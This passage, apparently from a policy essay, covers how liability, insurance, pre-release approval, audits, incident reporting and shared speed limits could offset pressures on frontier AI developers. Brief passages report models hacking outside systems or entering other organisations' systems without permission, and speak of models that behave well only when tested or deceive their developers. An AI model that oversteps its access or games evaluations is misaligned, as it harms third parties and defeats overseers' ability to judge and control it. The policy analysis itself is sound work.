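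| Damage to the public | Private insurance pays | Owners pay, per reactor | Left for Congress to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $166 million | About $84 billion |

The cap weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. Above $500 million in damage, the owner of the reactor at fault pays the same as the owner of every other reactor, or about a ninety-fifth of that damage. Above roughly $16 billion, that owner pays nothing more. The law also limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The law was meant to encourage private investment in nuclear power, and the cap makes it easier for investors to recover their capital by leaving the public with part of the risk.

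Owners still have other reasons to be careful, because a serious accident destroys an expensive plant and government inspectors enforce detailed safety rules. The pool also gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their reactors. One specialised group, American Nuclear Insurers, provides all the liability cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that the group employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on the results.

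No US nuclear accident has yet cost more than the first layer of insurance. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs. This record doesn't show that the scheme prevents accidents, because nobody can observe how the same plants would have performed with unlimited liability.

In a similar pool of five AI developers, each would bear a fifth of the shared cost, which is a much stronger incentive than a ninety-fifth. But the developers would have to let an insurer or their rivals inspect work they normally keep secret.

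### Which AI developers could pay

Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability insurance. In mid-2025 he thought that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a bill of that size themselves, but that it might bankrupt Anthropic and other start-ups.

Anthropic's position had changed by September 2026, when it had enough money and available credit to pay $20 billion seven times over. Paying would be harder once its computing bills rise. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI could pay, because it might have to raise the money from investors frightened by a recent accident. Being judgment-proof therefore matters mainly for smaller developers, and for catastrophes whose damages would exceed even a very large company's value.

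In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way for liability to cover such catastrophes. He would combine strict liability with punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's losses, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one.

Suppose a fault causes harm of 10 in 99 cases out of 100, and harm of 10,000 in the other case. A developer worth 1,000 would leave 9,000 of the larger harm unpaid. A court could add about 91 to the damages in each smaller case, raising them from 10 to 101. On average, the developer would then pay for all the harm, and it would pay the extra while it was still solvent. But to set the extra amount, the court has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

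### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control, which makes it riskier to sell a product first and fix it later.

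The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not a business's lost profits. A manufacturer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the fault with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes that defence. AI developers could use the defence often, since even they can't fully explain their models. The directive also doesn't require insurance, so it does little about firms that can't pay.

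The United States has no comparable national rule. State courts apply negligence and product liability law, and they have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the maker of the chatbot Character.AI, after the death of a teenager who had used it. That ruling doesn't settle the question nationally.

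Negligence law is poorly suited to an industry whose firms are racing each other. Trout notes that courts tend to judge a firm's care by comparing it with the best practice in its industry. If all developers shorten their tests to keep up with each other, courts may come to see short tests as reasonable. Strict liability avoids this problem because a firm pays for the harm it causes, whatever its rivals do.

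### Insurers' doubts about AI

Insurers are trying to limit what they might have to pay out over AI. S&P Global reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to restrict their liability for claims involving AI. According to Insurance Journal (2026), insurers have also shown growing interest in three standard clauses that remove coverage for harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Nobody yet knows how widely insurers will adopt these clauses, and some may prefer to cover AI for a higher premium.

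Insurance exclusions for AI could make some firms more careful. A rich developer without insurance pays for its own accidents, and a travel agency whose policy excludes its chatbot has more reason to pay for a safer model. But people harmed by a small uninsured company may get nothing if it can't afford to compensate them.

Insurers have little experience to draw on when they price AI risks. Trout reviewed how they handled other unfamiliar risks and concluded that they do fairly well when they know what kind of disaster to expect, as with nuclear accidents. They did badly with terrorism before September 2001 and with business closures during the Covid-19 pandemic, because they had not seriously considered those risks. He also cited research finding that pollution insurance sometimes made firms more careless about frequent, minor pollution but seems to have reduced rare, serious accidents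 such as leaks from storage tanks.

Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance only for AI catastrophes, preferably from a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. To win business, competing insurers might set premiums too low, and they might spend little on safety research that their rivals could copy. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it owned alone, since it would only be paying itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but says it did not fund the research.

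An insurer would need to observe how careful a developer is, or the premium would have the same weakness as the flat premium in the earlier example. The insurer could check how long testing lasted, how well the developer protected its model's weights and whether its misuse filters worked. It would be much harder to judge whether a model had merely learned to behave well during tests.

Even a good policy would cover only a small part of a catastrophe. Anthropic warned that the losses could exceed insurers' capacity and expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Partial cover can still help. In the earlier example, the firm would spend the 10 if it had to insure just 200 of the 1,000, because the spending would cut its premium from 20 to 10. But an insurer that can lose at most $20 billion has no financial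 reason to care whether an accident would cost $20 billion or $2 trillion.

Trout has suggested that the government could charge developers for the risk that private insurers can't cover. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm, the annual charge would be $5 billion, and a developer that halved the risk would save $2.5 billion a year. Because the developer pays before any disaster, the charge gives it a reason to reduce the risk even though it couldn't pay for the damage afterwards. However, the charge would be only as accurate as the government's estimate of the risk, and experts disagree widely about that risk.

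High premiums could also drive out small developers. In Texas this mostly helped, because the small firms that left had the worst records. In AI, it could improve or reduce safety. Small developers may be safer than large ones if their models are less capable, but in many of the race models, developers rush less when they have fewer competitors.

### Pressures that liability can and can't offset

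Liability works best when developers neglect safety measures that are hard to see. Competition gives a developer little reason to protect third parties, but strict liability makes it pay for the injuries it causes them. Every rival faces the same rule, so a careful developer is at less of a disadvantage.

This depends on victims being able to show which model harmed them, which can be hard if a criminal used several models or a customer changed the model after buying access to it. In the main version of his model, Tsoy assumes that the AI provider isn't liable at all, because it doesn't fully control what its customers do. Suppose a solvent developer could spend 10 to prevent expected harm of 50, but victims could prove their case only one time in six. The developer would save only about 8 in expected damages, so the spending would not be worthwhile for it.

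Insurance can also counter the effects of debt and a shortage of cash. A struggling developer may not expect to survive the years a lawsuit can take, but its insurance premium is due this year, so safer practices that lower the premium save it money immediately. The insurer might also notice if the developer overworked its testers. But a developer short of cash still has to find the money for the premium, and a government that wanted to keep it in business might relax the insurance requirement.

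Liability is weakest against the pressure to launch before a rival. In the earlier estimate, two more weeks of testing cost a developer about $140 million in delayed profit and $480 million in business lost to a competitor. Suppose the tests would prevent $300 million of expected harm. Waiting would be better for society, because the $480 million is mostly a transfer between companies. But a developer liable for all of the harm would still release the model at once, since waiting would cost it about $620 million and save it only $300 million.

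## Approval, audits, incident reports and shared limits on speed

In the last example, if a law made every developer run the same tests before release, a rival could no longer take business by skipping them. Waiting two weeks would then cost the developer only about $140 million, which is less than the harm the tests prevent.

### Approval before release

The FDA already requires approval before implanted pacemakers can be sold. A similar rule for AI would remove the reward for launching an untested product, but developers would still benefit from finishing first, because a company that trains its model faster could submit it sooner. Some of the rush would therefore move to the stages before the review, including the company's own tests.

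The main drawback is delay. The $140 million works out at $10 million a day, so a 30-day review would cost the developer about $300 million. The FDA's premarket approvals have recently averaged 599 days, which would be far too long for AI. Developers replace their models every few months, so a model would be obsolete long before the regulator finished reviewing it.

A long review can also add to the pressure to recover capital. A developer with no other business has to keep paying for computing while it waits, and may save money by cutting work the regulator can't see. A deadline for decisions would help, but a regulator that ran out of time would have to either refuse or approve a model it hadn't finished testing.

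The United States has something close to an approval system, although it is officially voluntary. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that led to a framework for testing new models. Under it, developers can give the government advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). One of the framework's thresholds is classified. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the policy but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (Fortune, 2026).

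The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an analysis that calls the result a licensing system in practice. At $10 million a day, 20 days off the market would cost a developer about $200 million, which is enough to make it take a nominally voluntary review seriously.

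Developers and the public can't see the rules, though. In September a coalition asked Trump to release the framework, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Secret criteria make it hard for developers to plan their tests, and for anyone else to tell whether the government held a model back because it was dangerous or because its maker was out of favour.

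### Clearances that expire and permits that a regulator can withdraw

Some faults appear only after many people have used a product, so a single approval can't catch them. One answer is a clearance that expires unless the company submits new evidence. The software firm in the earlier example launched with 400 bugs because it could patch them later. With an expiring clearance, it might still launch early, but it would have to fix the serious bugs by a deadline or stop selling.

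Expiry also changes who loses from inaction. To force a recall, a regulator has to build a case while customers keep using the product. When a clearance expires, the company has to make the case, and it loses sales until it does. Suppose a study of how a model behaves in real use would cost $20 million. A company facing a $1 million fine for skipping the study will skip it. If the company would instead lose $10 million a day in sales, the study would save it money by preventing a lapse of more than two days.

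Expiring clearances would suit AI-enabled medical devices fairly well. Many of their recalls come within a year of clearance, so regulators deciding on a renewal after one year could draw on considerable experience. Regulators could also stop new devices from relying on a comparison device whose clearance had lapsed.

Time-limited clearances suit frontier models less well, because a one-year clearance would often outlast the model. Tying clearance to use might work better. For example, a developer could get permission to serve a million people, then have to show what happened before serving ten million or letting the model control new kinds of software. These limits would not cover copies of a model whose weights the developer had published.

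Regulators may also be unwilling to let a clearance lapse when thousands of businesses depend on the model. A developer that expects them to extend the deadline has little reason to hurry with its evidence. Regulators could more believably threaten smaller steps, such as barring new customers or making the developer switch existing ones back to an older model.

California's treatment of driverless taxis shows how much a permit can matter. Losing its permit hurt Cruise far more than its fine did. The state withdrew only Waymo's permission to drive on freeways, which gave the company a strong reason to fix the fault while the rest of its service kept running.

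The threat of losing a permit can discourage companies from reporting faults if reporting also leads to suspension. Suppose a company caught hiding a fault would lose $250 million. If reporting the fault leads to a suspension that costs $200 million, the company loses less on average by staying silent unless the chance of being caught is above 80%. If a company that reports promptly loses only $20 million, that threshold falls to 8%. Regulators should therefore save the longest suspensions for companies that conceal faults, and let those that report them resume operating as soon as they have made repairs.

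### Inspectors who know the plant too well

In principle, an inspector can see how carefully a company tests its products, even though customers can't. But *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) used seven years of data from medical-device plants and found that the FDA's ratings stop predicting recalls when the inspector has visited the plant before.

Whatever the inspector's verdict, the recall rate was also 21% higher after an inspector's second visit to a plant, and 57% higher after the third, than after the first. The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 4,767 inspections, of which 1,570, or about a third, were repeat visits.

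The FDA may have sent inspectors back to plants that it already knew had problems, which would raise the recall rate without anyone becoming complacent. That doesn't explain as easily why the ratings stopped predicting recalls. Ball estimated in The Conversation that the remedy, sending a new inspector every time, would cost the FDA less than $1 million a year.

The evaluators from METR and elsewhere who work inside Anthropic could face the same problem. They need close access to understand what they are testing, but they will also get to know the people whose work they judge. Replacing the whole team each year would lose what it had learned, and few qualified people could take over. An evaluation team could instead keep some members and change the person who signs the report, while a second organisation repeats a few tests without seeing the first results.

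### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer for income has more reason to be lenient than a government inspector does. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in a field experiment there. They found, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, that auditors chosen and paid by the plants systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

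According to 3ie, the experiment covered 473 plants. For 233 of them, researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent agencies repeated some measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the plants then cut their pollution.

This is strong evidence that an auditor's pay affects what it reports, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system, but it can't show how much each part of the system contributed. An AI audit would also be harder to check than a measurement of chimney smoke, which a second team can repeat. Two teams testing a model may disagree about what counts as dangerous, and both may miss behaviour that the model shows only when it isn't being tested.

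If AI developers also had to pay into a central fund at the start of each year, a developer that later ran short of cash couldn't save money by cutting its audit. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $68 million a year from a company the size of Anthropic.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends other safeguards from older kinds of auditing. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers, accept limits on selling them other services, and wait before taking a job at a company they had audited. These rules are sensible, but they still let developers choose their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did.

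Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can check whether a company follows its own safety rules, but a developer may release several models between audits. Audits will therefore do more to correct careless habits than to prevent a rushed launch.

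### The White House accord

Six companies promised to accept outside audits on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
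- A separate internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer addresses a weakness in how companies handle safety warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Directors who heard such warnings directly could ask why nobody had acted on them.

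But the accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump also said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Gan points out that companies don't have to publish their audit results. Customers therefore can't use the results to choose a safer developer.

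Audits could also lead developers to speed up. When Gan assumed that audits made safety research more productive, developers in the model raced faster, which cancelled 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

### What happens after a company reports a fault

Rules that make companies report faults, and powers to order recalls, are meant to stop companies from selling a product and keeping quiet about its faults. For medical devices, the FDA can require reports and order recalls. Yet companies start almost all recalls themselves, and the FDA has ordered only four since Congress gave it that power in 1990. GAO lists the products as a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution.

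A rarely used power can still work as a threat. GAO says companies nearly always act before the FDA has to force them. They don't always act quickly. In 2023 an FDA inspector found that a company's warming blankets had burned patients and that the company had failed to report the burns as the law requires. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the company began a recall that December.

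The company also writes the plan for its own recall. FDA officials told GAO that they can recommend changes to the plan but can't make the company accept them. In 2022 the FDA warned hospitals about a breathing tube that could block patients' airways. The manufacturer issued a safety notice and new advice two days later, but it did not tell customers to stop using the tubes until July 2024. By then it had received 77 complaints, some about deaths.

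The agency also has too few people. It receives 2 million to 4 million reports of harm or malfunction each year. Its recall staff told GAO that they often don't read companies' progress reports or visit customers to check that a recall has worked, because they have to concentrate on the most dangerous recalls and the earliest stages. The office tried to add four people, but a federal hiring freeze in 2025 stopped it.

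AI regulators could easily repeat these mistakes. Mandatory incident reports do little unless somebody reads them, understands them and can order a remedy. For a hosted model, the power to make a developer switch customers back to an older version might be more useful than the power to order a full recall.

### State and European rules for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and explain any important change to it within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, so a company that repeated xAI's six-week delay with Grok 4 could now be breaking the law. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report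 dangers.

California's definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model generally counts only if somebody dies or is injured, although some cases in which a model deceives its developer also count. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. A developer might not have to report a case like that to the state if nobody was hurt.

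New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The fines are tiny for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation. A developer that loses $10 million for each day of delay would lose $1 million in under two and a half hours. Neither law makes a developer wait for approval, so the fines matter mainly when it decides whether to report a fault or hide it. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost the developer $50 million in lost business. Under the rule in Geng and Shi's model, a developer facing a $1 million penalty would report the incident only if the chance of discovery were above 98%. Whistleblowers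 may raise that chance, and the developer could lose far more customers over a cover-up than it would have lost over the fault.

The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $68 billion, the maximum is about $2 billion. In the same example, a fine that large would make reporting the incident worthwhile if the chance of discovery were above about 2%.

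The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It doesn't approve models in advance, so a developer can still launch early and deal with the regulator later. The deterrent effect also depends on whether officials are willing to impose penalties near the maximum.

| Rule | Status | Main requirement | Pressure it mainly offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish safety rules and model reports; report incidents | Selling first and keeping quiet about faults |
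| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish safety rules; report incidents within 72 hours | Selling first and keeping quiet about faults |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Neglect of safety that customers can't see |
| EU AI Act | In force | Test models, reduce risks and report incidents | Neglect of hidden safety; slow repair |
| US access framework | Voluntary, partly secret | Give the government early access to models | Early launch |
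| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Neglect of hidden safety |

The state laws may not last. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House complains about the cost of complying with different state laws. A separate White House proposal would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The proposal had not become law by July. If Congress passed it without adding equivalent federal duties, the United States would lose the only binding rules in this table passed by its own legislatures.

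### One limit for every developer

None of these rules limits how fast developers make their models more capable. A shared limit could cap the computing power each developer uses for capability research, or require them all to wait a set time before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of this kind, but only on its own.

As in Gan's model, a limit that binds every developer hurts each one much less than holding back alone would, because nobody falls behind. The model also suggests that a limit on speed would make other safety rules work better, since developers couldn't respond to the added safety by going faster. On Gan's bleak assumptions, if every developer has to spend 25% of its computing on safety, the chance of catastrophe is still 54% in a race, but only about 4% with a common limit on research.

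A shared limit on speed might ease the pressure to recover capital for a while, because developers could serve paying customers with the computing they can't use for research. The gain would shrink if they all did this at once and prices fell, and revenue from better models would arrive later. Developers that had signed contracts expecting rapid progress could be in serious financial trouble.

Somebody would have to enforce a shared limit on speed, because it leaves the developers in the same order and one that cheated could still pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that inspectors would need to notice cheating quickly, which probably means measuring how developers use their chips rather than waiting to see what they release.

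In Gan's model, the race would also stop if every developer published its research findings at once, because nobody could then get ahead by going faster. In practice, companies would keep some findings secret, and what they did publish would also help foreign rivals and criminals.

Competition from foreign rivals is also the most serious objection to a limit on speed. If a US law slowed American developers and the nearest Chinese company was six months behind, the law could provide about six months of extra time before that company caught up. It might also make the race more dangerous, since developers in several of the models take more risks when their rivals are close. A national limit therefore makes sense mainly as a short pause or as part of an international agreement that lets each side check whether the others are complying.

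Antitrust law is a more manageable obstacle. Competitors that agree to produce less may be breaking it, even if they mean well. The companies that signed the accord promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that this could raise antitrust concerns. US Justice Department guidance allows officials to weigh the benefits of some joint research and standards against the harm to competition. A limit set by a legislature would be safer, because companies that obey a law have not made a private agreement.

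Large companies might also use regulation to protect themselves. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press in 2023 that some experts and new competitors feared rules that would favour "deep-pocketed first-movers" over smaller companies. New York's revenue threshold partly addresses this concern by exempting small developers, but large ones can still influence the rules. The accord lets its signatories help write the standards they will follow. One of them is Nvidia, which makes money by selling chips to the others. The Straits Times also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This doesn't show that the gift influenced any decision about OpenAI's models, but it is a good reason to make the rules for access public.

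Finally, a limit delays whatever good the next models would do. Suppose they would bring benefits worth $500 billion a year, and a limit would postpone those benefits by a year and lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. The delay would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe would cost more than $50 trillion. If the limit lowered the chance by ten points, the figure would fall to $5 trillion. People who agree about the benefits can therefore disagree about the limit because they estimate the risk differently. The public seems open to a limit. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development. The poll doesn't show how much delay a government should impose, however, and it would be wise to set a date on which any limit ends unless new evidence supports extending it.

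### Matching designs to pressures

A shortage of cash is the hardest pressure to remove through regulation. Most of these designs cost money or delay revenue, so they can make the shortage worse unless developers pay for the safety work in advance. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has tried most of these designs on frontier AI.

| Design | Debt and shortage of cash | Overworked testers | Competition on hidden safety | Early launch | Selling first, repairing later |
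|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Can worsen it | Helps if tests have a minimum length | Helps | Helps most | Helps somewhat |
| Expiring clearances and withdrawable permits | Can worsen it | Little effect | Helps | Helps somewhat | Helps most |
| Independent audits | Help if developers prepay | Help | Help most if results are public | Little effect | Help somewhat |
| Incident reports and recall powers | Little effect | Little effect | Help somewhat | Little effect | Help if the regulator has enough staff |
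| Shared limit on speed | Could ease or worsen it | Helps | Little effect | Helps most | Little effect |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Help if premiums reflect risk | Help somewhat | Help most if victims can prove their case | Help least | Help somewhat |
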